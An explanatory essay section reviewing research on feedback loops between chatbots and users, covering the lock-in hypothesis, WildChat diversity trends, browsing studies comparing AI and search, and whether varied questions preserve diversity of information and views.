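### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which people learn from an AI while the AI learns from them. Suppose Ana suspects that coffee damages the heart and says so to a chatbot. Its developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, so the new version is slightly more likely to agree. When it does, Ana takes its answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She then expresses that opinion more confidently in later conversations, which the developer uses to train the following version.

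In their mathematical model, lock-in occurs when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users, setting both weights slightly above 0.1 is enough to cross the threshold. Below the threshold, new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. Above it, the repeated opinions gain weight exponentially while new evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a belief that early opinions largely determined.

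A chatbot with millions of users won't necessarily pass this threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues note, the weight on each person's opinion usually falls as the group grows. The proof shows that the group fails to reach the exact truth, but not how far off it ends up. Since the AI combines early evidence from everyone, the error could be small unless many people started with the same mistake.

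The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarized the group's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions moved toward one end of the range and lost most of their variety. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the researchers told the 100 copies how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, and copies of one model are more likely to agree than 100 people are.

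Qiu and colleagues took their real-world data from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, messages to GPT-4 became less varied over the year, while those to GPT-3.5 became more varied.

They then looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward each time. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures also pointed toward less variety after a switch, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

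This is weak evidence for the loop. It covers only three dates, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might have encouraged people to use the chatbot for different tasks. What people wrote about may also have little to do with what they believed, and the researchers did not observe whether the new versions had learned anything from users' opinions.

People can also break such a loop by checking the answers they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and others in which people can copy an AI that follows the population's average. Easy copying left the population better off overall only if people learned for themselves after a copied answer failed. Learning this way is realistic for a recipe or a piece of code, where failure is obvious, but someone who copies an opinion about rent caps may never find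 out that it was wrong.

### What people's browsing shows so far

The best direct evidence on browsing comes from *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), which followed 4,394 Americans who started using language models regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. The number of different websites they visited each week rose when they started and was still higher several weeks later, though by less. Their use of search engines also rose briefly.

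This doesn't prove that AI made people explore more. Someone planning a house move may start using ChatGPT and visit many new websites because of the move. Gholami and colleagues also cite work by Padilla and others, based on data from the same company, which found that people used traditional search less and visited certain kinds of websites less after adopting AI.

The study also examined individual browsing sessions from a second group of 308 people, recorded from May 2025. Among those who used language models, only about 8% of sessions involved one. When they combined AI with search, they visited about two more websites than when they only searched, after controlling for session length. Sessions with an AI Overview also included more websites. This is compatible with the drop in clicks that Pew recorded, because people may skip the links on a results page and visit other sites later.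 Google also tends to show Overviews for questions that involve more browsing anyway.

Gholami and colleagues conclude that language models send people to a wider range of websites than search engines do, but the difference is tiny. In the five minutes after an AI query, people's visits were equivalent to an even spread across about 2.04 destinations, compared with 1.96 after a search. Over the whole session, visits were slightly less concentrated after a search on one of the two measures of concentration. The data support the more modest statement in the paper's abstract, that traffic is no more concentrated after AI use than after search.

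Even that concerns how varied each person's browsing is, which can increase while the population's attention becomes more concentrated. Testing for homogenization would require comparing where different users went.

A clearer warning sign is that people may be publishing less for others to find. Gholami and colleagues cite two studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, after the release of ChatGPT. If the missing questions were mostly ones the site had already answered, little was lost. But when someone solves a new problem in a private chat, there is no public answer for other people to find or for the next model to learn from. A similar decline at Wikipedia would affect far more subjects.

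### Can varied questions protect variety again?

In search, varied queries weakened the popularity loop because they led people to little-known pages. Each visit also gave the author a reader, who might link to the page and help others find it. An AI model with retrieval can also find little-known pages, since a question about accordions should lead it to pages about accordions. But if the user reads only the model's answer, the author gets no visitor and probably no link. A model that answers from training alone may be worse at passing on little-known information, because models are less reliable on facts that appear rarely in their training text.

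Asking about many subjects also does little to preserve the range of views on any one of them. In Druck and Smith's simulations, the answers to each question collapsed separately, so asking about other subjects would not have kept them varied. People could still get different answers by wording the same question differently, but that helps less if the AI interprets every version the same way.

Varied questions should therefore help keep obscure subjects findable, as long as people keep writing about them. Many people explain accordion repair without being paid, but even they usually want readers. Varied questions will do much less to keep minority views findable on questions that everyone asks.
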